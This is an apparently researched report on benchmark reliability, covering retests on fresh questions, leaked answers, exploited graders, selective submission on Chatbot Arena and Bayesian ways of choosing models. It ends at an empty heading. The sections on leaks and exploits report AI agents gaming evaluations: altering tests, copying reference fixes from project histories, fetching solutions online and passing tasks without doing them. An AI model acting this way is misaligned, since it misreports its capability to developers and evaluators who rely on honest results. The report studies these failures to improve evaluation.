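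Roelofs and colleagues also fitted separate lines to the top 10% of submissions by public score. In two of the four largest competitions, the line still followed the diagonal. In the third, on predicting insurance purchases, public scores were about 1 point too high. In the fourth, on speech recognition, private scores were higher than public ones. A gap of 1 point is small, but the scores of the top 10% often spanned only a few points. The largest competition had 35,247 submissions, so its top 10% contained about 3,500, and a line fitted to that many could miss a downturn among the top fifty.

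They chose not to study changes of rank, because many submissions with nearly equal scores can swap places by luck alone. In *MS MARCO* (2021), a paper on a search-engine benchmark, for example, the leader on 5,793 public queries ranked third or fourth on average when the organisers repeatedly resampled 45 private queries. A sample that small is weak evidence that the leader was really worse than the entries it beat on the public queries.

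*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites the ImageNet and Kaggle studies as surprising evidence that heavy reuse of a test does not spoil its ranking. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), however, warns that competitors can easily overfit a public leaderboard. The ImageNet and Kaggle studies cover models that could adapt to a test only through tuning and repeated scoring. Language models learn from text across the internet, which may include a public benchmark's questions and answers word for word, so their scores can have much larger errors.

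### Grade-school mathematics

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k, a fresh version of the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Human writers produced its 1,205 problems without help from language models. To check that the difficulty matched, the researchers gave people 15 minutes on each set. These people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. Other people tried to pick out one new problem mixed in with four old ones, and succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

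The study reports old and new scores for 63 models under the same prompt. Yi-6B-Chat dropped the most, falling 8 points from 43.7% to 35.7%. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored about the same or slightly better.

The next table sorts the 28 models with original scores above 70% into four bands of seven.

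| Original scores in the band | Average on old problems | Average on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 71.9% to 76.7% | 74.5% | 73.1% |
| 78.5% to 80.2% | 79.2% | 78.6% |
| 80.6% to 87.4% | 84.5% | 81.6% |
| 88.7% to 93.1% | 90.5% | 90.3% |

The averages rise throughout, and the top band loses the least. GPT-4o had the highest score on both sets, with 93.1% and 92.9%.

Some models still fell below others that had originally scored lower. Math-Shepherd, a small model specialised in mathematics, dropped from 82.6% to 75.4%, and from 12th place to 20th. Grouping the models more finely produces a dip in average new scores in the middle of the range. The three models that originally scored between 79.2% and 80.2% average 81.7% on the new problems, while the next three, which originally scored between 80.6% and 82.6%, average 77.7%. The first three are two Gemini models and Claude 3 Opus, and the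 next three include Math-Shepherd and another mathematics specialist. Tuning models on problems like the old ones may have caused the dip, but the comparison includes only six models, and trying enough groupings will produce a dip somewhere.

A retest with the same prompt and the same grader also repeats some errors. The program that graded GSM8K and the newer GSM1k could mark a right answer wrong if the model wrote it in an unexpected format. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 18.7% on GSM8K and 21.7% on GSM1k. With another prompt, it scored 76.0% and 69.6%. The two standard-prompt scores were close, but both understated the model's ability by about 50 points.

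### New mathematics contests

Mathematics contests supply fresh problems every year. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 language models on 2025 contests, usually within days of the event. It compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of two American high-school contests, the AIME and the HMMT. Because one year's problems may be harder than another's, it used human contestants' results to estimate what 2024 score to expect from a given 2025 score.

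Many models did better on the 2024 AIME than this comparison predicted, often by 10% to 20%. QwQ-Preview-32B exceeded its expected score by about 40%, a far larger gap than any in the GSM1k study. The gaps were much smaller on the less well-known HMMT. The researchers attribute the AIME results to models having trained on the old problems. Fresh contests are not entirely new either, since eight of the 2025 AIME problems resembled ones already online.

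An error of 40% could easily lift a weak model above stronger ones. Checking whether it caused a reversal would require averaging the 2025 scores of models with similar 2024 scores. Balunovic and colleagues instead report rank correlations between three 2025 contests, the AIME, the HMMT and the CMIMC. These correlations exceed 0.8, so ability on one contest largely carries over to the others.

Their published scores for 12 leading models show how easily a false reversal can appear among the top models. The three with the highest 2025 AIME scores were GPT-5, GLM 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and the next three were Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4 and GPT-OSS-120B.

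| Models, by AIME 2025 score | AIME | HMMT | BRUMO | CMIMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top three | 93.3% | 85.3% | 93.3% | 79.0% |
| Next three | 90.5% | 91.4% | 93.6% | 84.8% |

The three leaders on the AIME did worse on average than a lower-scoring group on all three other contests, including by 6 points on the HMMT and the CMIMC. But the AIME has only 30 problems. Each model answered every problem four times, and by the researchers' method the margin of error on a single model's score is about 5 points, which is larger than the gap between the two groups on the AIME. Most of the apparent reversal comes from GLM 4.5, which placed second on the AIME and ninth on the CMIMC.

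Limiting the table to the 12 models with the best overall results also biases the comparison. A model that did poorly on the HMMT and the CMIMC could get into the table only if it did well elsewhere. Selecting models by their average can therefore create a negative relationship between contests that doesn't exist across all models. A sound retest has to choose models by their original scores or without using scores at all. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes the platform's later additions, including the 2026 AIME and HMMT, so researchers could repeat the comparison with newer models.

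### Fresh and private coding tasks

Coding benchmarks usually take their tasks and solutions from public software projects. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of tasks that experts wrote from scratch, cites evidence that leading models can reproduce SWE-bench solutions far more often than comparable code from elsewhere. This makes retests on new or private code especially useful.

*SWE-rebench* (2025) continuously collects software problems so that researchers can test models on problems that arose after the models were trained. It compared open models released in 2024 or early 2025 on SWE-bench Verified and on tasks from March and April 2025. DeepSeek's models were the strongest on both.

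*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 731 public tasks and on 276 private tasks from startups' code. Six entries appear in both sets of results. The public scores below come from runs limited to 50 steps and a cost of $2.

| Model | Public tasks solved | Private tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3% | 14.9% |
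| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Every score fell, by 1.3 to 10.2 points. Opus 4.1 moved from third place to first, and Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook Sonnet 4. Both changes could be luck, since Opus solved only about six more private tasks than GPT-5, and Gemini about three more than Sonnet. Pairing the six entries from the highest public score down gives average private scores of about 15%, 13% and 7%, so higher public scores still go with higher private scores on average.

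The run settings affect the models' ranking at least as much as the questions do. In the study's main public results, Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of tasks and GPT-5 solved 41.8%, but in the cost-limited runs they solved 17.6% and 25.9%. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* summary compares Opus's private score of 17.8% with its public score of 22.7%, which comes from the cost-limited runs. Mixing the two settings would make a difference caused by the cost limit look like an effect of the private questions.

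Faulty public tasks complicate the comparison further. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks and found some that an agent could pass by cheating. The field has also changed a great deal since the six entries were tested. According to OpenAI, the best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, reports that by October 2026 Muse Spark 1.1 led both of Scale AI's standardized leaderboards, with 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the private ones, and that no model had led both before. Here the model with the highest public score was also the best on private code, but that doesn't show whether higher public scores go with higher private scores among the other models.

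*RealSWE* (2026) kept the underlying tasks but rewrote the requests to resemble those of real users, which often leave out useful details. All seven models solved fewer tasks, with drops of 4.0 to 8.0 points and an average drop of 6.4. Among four models near the top, the gap between best and worst widened from 1.7 to 3.3 points. The experiment measures how well models cope with vague requests. It is a weaker check for leaks than new tasks would be, because a model that had memorised a solution might still recognise the task.

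*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) rescored four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, on existing questions rather than fresh ones. It gave no credit for questions that appeared to have leaked. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from the highest average, 85.2%, to the lowest, 68.6%. But a model might have answered some of the discounted questions correctly without the leak. If all four models would have earned two-thirds of their lost credit anyway, ERNIE would narrowly return to first place, but if they would have earned only half, it would remain last. Only new questions could show which fraction is closer to the truth.

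### When the new questions differ from the old

Harder questions lower everyone's score, but they should not reverse the order of models if performance depends on a single skill. Recht and colleagues describe a simple case in which a model has skill s, and the difficulty of the questions is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². Its expected accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Raising μ makes the test harder and reduces every model's accuracy, but a more skilled model still does better. The curve of new scores against old can become steeper or flatter, as it did with the rebuilt image tests, but it cannot turn down. A downturn on questions that are merely harder would therefore be good evidence of a reversal.

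Rankings can also change because the new questions are of a different kind. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, ranked models once on public datasets alone and once with internal government material added. The rank correlation between the two was 0.91 for summarising documents and 0.88 for answering questions. In question answering, models moved 4.2 places on average, and higher-ranked models moved more. These figures understate the disagreement between public and internal material, because the public datasets count towards both rankings.

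A model's score may drop on such a test because the model is good at general questions but poor at German administrative ones, rather than because its public score was inflated. The distinction matters a great deal to someone investigating leaks but little to a ministry choosing a model, since either way the model is less suited to the ministry's work than its public score suggested.

Together, the retests are good evidence against a reversal across a broad range of scores, in which the stronger half of a leaderboard would do worse on new questions than the weaker half. This did not happen with image classifiers, Kaggle submissions or school mathematics. The retests are much weaker evidence against a reversal among the first few places, because the largest retest of language models with published scores has only seven models in its top band and the coding comparison has only six entries in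 all.

Published models have also passed their developers' own checks. A faulty checkpoint with an absurdly high score may never reach a public leaderboard, because someone notices the fault before release. Retests of released models therefore can't show how often a faulty checkpoint gets the top score in a developer's internal comparisons, which may cover hundreds of versions on one short test.

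Deng and colleagues have kept 858 further SWE-Bench Pro tasks private. Scoring the whole leaderboard on these would be a stronger test than their comparison with startup code. The private tasks come from different projects but resemble the public ones, so a change in the models' ranking would be easier to interpret. The set stays fresh only if people use it sparingly, because every reported score reveals a little about the answers. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) points to the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning competition whose organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting after reporting about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

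## Leaked tests, exploited graders and selective submission

Rare, large errors are the most likely to make a higher score imply lower expected capability, provided they are at least as common among weak candidates as among strong ones. Leaked answers and exploited graders can cause such errors. Both have occurred on published benchmarks, and in one 2026 audit, subtracting the passes that models got by exploiting the test changes the order of some of them. Companies that test many variants in private and publish only one cause a milder problem, mainly that the published score is too high.

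### A perfect score

Suppose 1% of models have seen the answers to a 100-question test and get everything right, while no other model has a true pass rate above 90%. A model that hasn't seen the answers has at most a 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, chance of a perfect score. Out of 100,000 models, about 1,000 get perfect scores because of the leak and at most about three get them without it. At least 99.7% of perfect scores therefore come from the leak.

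If the leak is unrelated to capability, a perfect score implies only average capability, as in the earlier memorisation example. Suppose half the candidates have a true rate of 70% and half have 90%. Expected capability then falls from just under 90% at a score of 99 to 80% at a score of 100.

The leak could be much rarer and still explain most perfect scores, as long as it reached more than about one candidate in 38,000. The result is more sensitive to the 90% ceiling on honest candidates' true rates. If one honest candidate in a hundred had a true rate of 99%, that candidate would have a 37% chance of a perfect score, and the leak's share of perfect scores would drop to about 73%.

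A developer therefore needs better evidence for the ceiling than the fact that no earlier model has exceeded it. Faults in the test can provide that evidence. If the answer key is wrong on ten of 100 questions, an honest model is very unlikely to match it on all ten. Some researchers build such a ceiling on purpose. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by exploiting the test.

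### Unanimous evidence

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the same effect in repeated measurements. In their first example, a laboratory wants to know whether a Roman pot found in Britain came from Britain or Italy, which are equally likely beforehand. It tests for a trace element, and the result is positive 70% of the time for British clay and 30% of the time for Italian clay. But 1% of pots, half of them from each country, come from makers who added the element themselves. These pots test positive 90% of the time, wherever they come from. After n positive results in a row,

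P(British) = [0.495 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.005 × 0.9ⁿ] / [0.495 × (0.7ⁿ + 0.3ⁿ) + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ]

This probability peaks at 95% after five positive results, then falls to 90% after ten and 62% after twenty, and eventually settles at 50%. Each further positive result favours an adulterated pot over an ordinary British one, because the chance of a positive result is 0.9 for an adulterated pot and 0.7 for an ordinary British one.

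A model that has memorised a benchmark's answers can score well without the ability being tested, much as an adulterated product can pass a laboratory test. Making the benchmark longer doesn't solve the problem, since a perfect score on 1,000 questions is even more likely to come from memorised answers than a perfect score on 100.

Unanimous witnesses at a police line-up can also become weaker evidence of guilt as their number grows. Gunn and colleagues use earlier experiments to estimate that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They assume that 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. The probability of guilt then peaks with three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the peak comes at five witnesses, and ten who agree are weaker evidence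 than three. They connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all 23 judges condemned him. They acknowledge that judges who talk to each other do not reach independent verdicts, so the numbers for the court are only illustrative.

Gunn and colleagues conclude that a decision rule with a minimum threshold also needs a maximum if such hidden failures are possible. But they also describe two changes to the pot example. If 80% of the adulterated pots are British, the probability settles at 80% instead of 50%. Similarly, the expected capability of a model with a perfect benchmark score is the average capability of the candidates that saw the answers. If the test still distinguishes slightly between British and Italian pots after adulteration, the probability falls and then rises again towards certainty. This corresponds to a benchmark leak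 after which the stronger of the affected models still score higher.

### Leaks that favour weak candidates

A leak that favours weak candidates can make those above a cutoff worse on average than the whole pool. This cannot happen when errors are independent of capability. The earlier field had 900 weak candidates with a true rate of 40% and 100 strong ones with 70%. If a leak raises the scores of 4% of the weak candidates to 95 and reaches none of the strong ones, a cutoff of 70 admits all 100 strong candidates and 36 weak ones, with an average true rate of 62%. Raising the cutoff to 90 leaves only the 36 weak ones, whose average of 40% is below the whole field's 43%.

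If a developer draws K candidates from a large pool with these proportions and keeps the top scorer, the winner's expected true rate, in percent, is

W(K) = 40 + 30 × (0.964ᴷ − 0.864ᴷ)

Here 0.964ᴷ is the chance that no candidate has the leak, and 0.864ᴷ is the chance that every candidate is weak and doesn't have the leak. The winner's expected rate peaks at about 54% with 13 candidates. With 63 or more, it is below the 43% expected from a random choice.

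If no honest candidate can reach the cutoff, those who pass are worse on average than the pool whenever the leak reaches a larger share of the weak candidates than of the strong ones, even if the difference is small. For example, if it reaches 3% of the weak candidates and 2% of the strong ones, 27 weak and 2 strong candidates pass, and their average is 42%.

Either weaker or stronger models could gain more from leaks and loopholes. Weaker models have more to gain from a shortcut because stronger ones can often do the task without it, but finding a shortcut also takes skill. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, found examples of both patterns when it searched the logs of its past evaluations. On Cybench, a set of computer-security puzzles, only OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, two of the more capable models CAISI had tested, managed to look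 up solutions online and submit them. On SWE-bench Verified, the smaller o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the software, while none of the other four models, including o3 and GPT-5, did so. Those five passes added only one percentage point to o4-mini's score.

### Passing without doing the task

Audits have found much larger possible errors. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, assessed ten tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. One was τ-bench, in which an agent handles customers' requests. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the grader checks that the booking database is unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore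 passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o scored.

Several newer models have also scored less than 38% on these tasks. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran 14 models on 50 airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, but GPT-5 scored 30%, o3 20% and DeepSeek R1 10%. The flaw is much smaller in τ-bench's retail tasks, where *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run passes 5 of 115.

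The same flaw also inflates the scores of real agents that give up easily, which favours weak candidates. An agent that solves a quarter of the feasible airline tasks and correctly refuses half of the forbidden requests scores about 34.5%, while one that gives up on every task scores 38%.

Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without doing any of them, because it could alter the tests. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated auditor that looks for such weaknesses and got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. The error in a score on these benchmarks can therefore be almost as large as the full range of the scale.

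These audits show which attacks are possible, and real models have used some of the same weaknesses. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the projects' stored history. If it had failed all of those tasks instead, its score would have been about 61%.

### Exploits in actual evaluations

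Luo and colleagues at Scale AI audited 3,810 runs in which models had passed a task on one of five agent benchmarks. Language models judged whether each pass was earned. A run counted as a violation only if there was evidence that the model had deliberately used an illegitimate method that affected, or was meant to affect, its grade. The most common violation was finding the reference solution in a project's history.

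On SWE-bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for the later Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

The table compares the last two models from each company in the study. The last column shows the tasks passed minus the tasks with violations.

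| Benchmark and model | Tasks passed | Tasks with a violation | Tasks passed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 33 |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 78 | 10 | 68 |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 0 | 68 |

On SWE-bench Pro, the older model of each pair passed more tasks, but the newer one passed far more without a violation. Fable 5.1 failed 13 tasks that Fable 5 had passed, and Fable 5 had committed a violation on 12 of them. A developer who wants honest solutions would choose the wrong model from each pair by only counting passes on these tasks.

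This is the most direct evidence from real models that exploits can change a ranking, but it has weaknesses. The comparison uses tasks that the older models had passed, which favours those models in the count of passes, so the newer models may not have scored lower overall. A violation also does not prove that a model could not have solved the task honestly. Fable 5 committed violations on 24 of the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, and Fable 5.1 solved most of those 36 without any. The models also did not all have the same access to the internet and to project histories. Luo and colleagues say this may explain part of the recent fall in violations, and they do not attribute the fall to better-behaved models.

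The automated judges may also be wrong about some runs. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs, and in five cases they disagreed about whether the model had earned its pass. On the 31 runs where their more detailed labels matched, the judges always agreed with them.

Blocking an exploit and rerunning the models gives better evidence of what they can do. In one engineering task, three models had passed by finding online the description of an industrial robot that they were supposed to reconstruct. After Luo and colleagues cut off internet access, each model tried three more times, and only one of the nine attempts succeeded. In another task, removing the answer from the project's history was not enough, because a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere, and a model found it in one of seven new attempts.

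### How common such errors are

Known cases are a poor guide to how often such errors happen, because people are more likely to investigate surprisingly high scores. An exploit that raises a weak model to an ordinary score may never be noticed.

The rates of cheating found by systematic searches differ enormously between tests. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that models cheated successfully in at least 0.3% of CAISI's runs on Cybench and at least 4.8% on its internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. On SWE-bench Verified, models cheated successfully by looking up newer code in at least 0.1% of runs and by fooling the tests in at least 0.2%. Luo and colleagues cite an analysis by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which o3 exploited the scoring in 30.4% of runs on one benchmark and 0.7% on another.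 They mention that o3 could see the scoring function on the first benchmark, which may have contributed to the difference.

An accurate estimate of a benchmark's overall error rate would not show whether its ranking is wrong, because errors that all models share leave their order unchanged. On CVE-Bench, CAISI found that several models had exploited the same few tasks, so some of the error was shared. For a higher score to imply lower expected capability, some models must gain much more from the errors than others, and those that gain most must be weak enough for their gains to mislead.

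Researchers can also plant opportunities to cheat and count how many a model takes. *CheatBench* (2026) did this for ten categories of task and found that cheating was common among current agents. It warns that a low rate shows only that an agent took few of the planted opportunities. The rate could be higher or lower on a benchmark with different loopholes.

Some developers and leaderboards now check for exploits. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of two new models, states that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to exploits. The developer removed the leaked histories, reviewed its own runs and found no significant cheating. Terminal-Bench removed one entry whose agent contained stored solutions and another that included the test files, which the submitter called an accident. It also gave zero to runs where a third agent had fetched solutions from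 the internet. Terminal-Bench now requires a log of every passing run and uses an AI judge to look for exploits.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that rates models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many private variants on it without having to publish all the results. They counted 27 variants from Meta in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, a competing developer.

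Publishing only the best of these variants is best-of-N selection, so the published rating overstates the variant's quality even if voting is fair. The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain in the highest rating and reported about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage, but about 100 points for 10 variants in another. If the ratings are normally distributed, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second requires one of about 65. Some of the simulated gain comes from real differences between variants, so only part of it is overstatement.

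The leaderboard's operators objected that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary choice of spread. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest rating among 50 equally good variants would be about 14 points too high on average.

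Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. Both sides are right, because luck alone explains the gap and publishing only the higher rating would still be misleading. Singh and colleagues then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which were rated 1059 and 1097. Some of that gap is probably a real difference in how much voters liked the answers, and LMArena argues that helping companies find their best version is good.

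Votes cast after the selection reduce the overstatement. If a rating combines 2,000 of them with 2,000 earlier votes, only about half of the original boost from luck remains. LMArena said it would mark a model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 votes from after its release, if the model's developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel.

If every company tests the same number of equally variable models, selective submission raises all the ratings together and does not change the ranking. It can change the ranking when the numbers differ. Suppose one company's variants all have a true rating of 1200 and another company's model has a true rating of 1210, with a standard error of 10 points on each measured rating. If the first company tests 20 variants and publishes the best result, and the second tests only one model, the first company ranks higher with its weaker model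 about 78% of the time.

Selective submission would reverse the order across the leaderboard only if weaker developers tested more variants than stronger ones. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories, and the most from Meta, Google and Amazon. LMArena says that any developer may test as many as its capacity allows, and that large companies submit more because they develop more. If the companies with the best models also test the most variants, selection exaggerates their lead.

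### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the software developer Simon Willison first reported that Maverick was in second place, then added a correction that the ranked model was not the one Meta had released. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

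LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. LMArena then published more than 2,000 comparisons between that version and other models. The Decoder reports that the version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the leaderboard's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled the entry as experimental.

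The 30-place gap is between two different models, so it does not measure how far luck inflated one model's rating. But the advertised rating was seriously wrong for a buyer who wanted the released Maverick. More votes on the experimental version would only have made the wrong model's rating more precise.

The case also complicates LMArena's first reply to Singh and colleagues, that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison objected that this misses their main point, because a company can still test dozens of variants and release the one with the highest rating.

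Whether the experimental version's rating was an error depends on what the person choosing a model wants. Voters may have preferred its style. The leaderboard's operators, who now call it Arena, defend rewarding style on the grounds that communicating well is part of being a good chat model. They also worry that stylish answers can hide mistakes, and have added a separate ranking for factual accuracy. For a developer building a medical reference tool, votes for an appealing but wrong answer are errors that favour a less accurate model.

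## Rules for choosing a model from noisy scores

To get the most capable model on average, a developer should choose the candidate with the highest posterior mean, which is the candidate's expected capability given all the evidence. If all the candidates took the same test and luck in the questions is the only error, that candidate also has the highest score. A lower-scoring candidate can have the highest posterior mean when some scores are more precise than others, or when leaks and faults make the highest scores suspect. In those cases, the developer needs good estimates of the prior and the errors, or a retest on fresh questions.

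### Ranking by posterior mean

Given all the scores, candidate i has a posterior mean capability of E[Vᵢ | all scores], and the developer maximizes expected capability by shipping the candidate with the highest posterior mean. The same reasoning applies to a shortlist. If a rule accepts a candidate with a posterior mean of 55 and rejects one with 60, swapping them raises the list's expected average without making it longer. Lagziel and Lehrer (2019), in *A Comparison of Noisy Signals in Screening*, use this argument to show that the best way to accept a fixed share of candidates is to accept every candidate whose posterior mean reaches some threshold.

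If all errors are normal with the same standard deviation, ranking by score is optimal, and *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) calls this case trivial. Unequal precision changes the ranking, as in the earlier pool where a precise score of 65 implied more capability than a noisy 80. Leaked answers also change the ranking. In the earlier example where 2% of the candidates had seen the answers, a score of 95 implies a true pass rate of 43%, while a score of 70 implies 70%.

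If the prior is correct, the winner's posterior mean needs no further correction for the winner's curse. In the earlier example with sixteen candidates, the winner's score averaged 75.0, and the posterior mean at that score is 62.5, which is also the winner's average capability. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* for cases where each candidate's true value is a fresh draw from the prior. They add that a team still needs a correction if it tests one proposed change many times and looks only at the results that passed.

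*Invidious Comparisons* (2020) points out that when scores differ in precision, different measures of success can lead to different selections. Suppose a model is useful only if its capability exceeds 65. In the pool with unequal precision, a model with a precise score of 60 has a posterior mean of 59.6 but only a 0.3% chance of exceeding 65. A model with a noisy score of 80 has a posterior mean of 53 but a 10% chance. In *Making the cut*, Henderson and Newton (2013) find that raw scores favour noisily measured candidates, while significance tests favour precisely measured ones. They propose a ranking that maximises the expected overlap between the reported top list and the true one.

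### Estimating the prior from the field

Developers can estimate the prior from the candidates' own scores, a method called empirical Bayes. In the simplest version, they subtract the variance due to luck from the variance of the scores and attribute the rest to real differences between the models.

Suppose 100 candidates each answer their own random draw of 400 questions, and their scores average 60% with a standard deviation of 4 points, or a variance of 16. At this pass rate, luck in 400 questions has a standard deviation of about 2.45 points, or a variance of 6. The remaining variance of 10 comes from differences in true capability, so to estimate a candidate's true pass rate, the developer should keep 10/16 of its score's distance from the average. A candidate that scores 70% has an expected true rate of about 66%.

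If the candidates all answer the same questions, some of the luck shifts every score together without adding to the spread, so the developer should subtract less than the full 6. If half the variance from luck is shared, the developer should subtract 3, and the same score of 70% implies about 68%.

The estimate is poor when there are few candidates. With normally distributed scores, the estimated variance of 16 has a standard error of about 2.3 for 100 candidates and 7.5 for ten, so with ten checkpoints, a developer can hardly tell how much they truly differ. Hu and Tang did the same kind of subtraction within each round of rewrites and set negative results to zero. A developer with few candidates can also use the spread among checkpoints from earlier training runs.

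Multiplying every candidate's lead by the same fraction lowers the estimates without changing their order. Xu and colleagues' bootstrap correction reduces the leaders' inflated scores but still leaves near-tied models hard to rank.

### Tests of Bayesian methods

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) treats each model's chance of answering each question correctly as unknown and starts with a uniform prior. It proves that the resulting posterior means rank models exactly as average accuracy does, provided that every model gets the same number of attempts. The Bayesian method therefore adds a margin of error but doesn't change which model ranks first. A better ranking requires a prior that contains some information about the models.

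They tried such priors in a simulation of eight newly updated models, basing each prior on the old version's answers to the same 30 questions. Using up to four old attempts per question improved the ranking when the new version had only a few attempts of its own. Using eight or sixteen also helped at first, but as more new results came in, the old results still outweighed them and made the ranking worse than it would have been with a uniform prior.

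*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested a prior on 20 real models and four mathematics contests. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the researchers ran every model 80 times per question and used the ranking by average as the reference. They then ranked the models from a single random run, with and without a prior based on one "greedy" run, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. The table shows how much the prior changed agreement with the reference ranking, measured on a scale from −1 to 1, and how much it reduced the variation in that agreement between runs.

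| Contest | Change in agreement | Reduction in variation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +0.020 | 42% |
| AIME 2025 | +0.008 | 17% |
| HMMT 2025 | −0.022 | 16% |
| BrUMO 2025 | +0.049 | 52% |

The prior made rankings steadier on all four contests but less accurate on the hardest, the HMMT, where greedy and random runs ranked the models most differently. When the researchers pooled the contests, agreement fell from 0.865 to 0.786. They recommend checking on a small sample that greedy and random runs agree before using one as a prior for the other.

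A prior can also come from another language model. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) used a language model's estimates to predict AI systems' results on hidden benchmarks, without using any graded answers. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.199 over 39 cases, compared with 0.250 for always predicting 50%. The estimates reduced the error in 33 of the cases. They provide some information, but much less than a benchmark run would.

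Hierarchical models estimate several levels of variation at once, such as differences between AI models, subjects and individual questions. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes *HiBayES*, software for fitting them. It gave similar results to conventional tests when comparing two AI models. On GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, it could handle tasks that the AI models always or never solved. The true capabilities were unknown in these examples, so they do not show whether the software would lead to better choices.

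Mudd and colleagues checked this more directly at Meta, using 167 online experiments that the company had repeated. They compared each estimate from the first run with the result of the second. Shrinking all the estimates towards a common average reduced the typical error by 12%, and a method that also adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment reduced it by 21%. These experiments measured changes to products, not AI models, but the problem of estimating an effect after selecting on it is the same.

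### How a wrong prior or error model misleads

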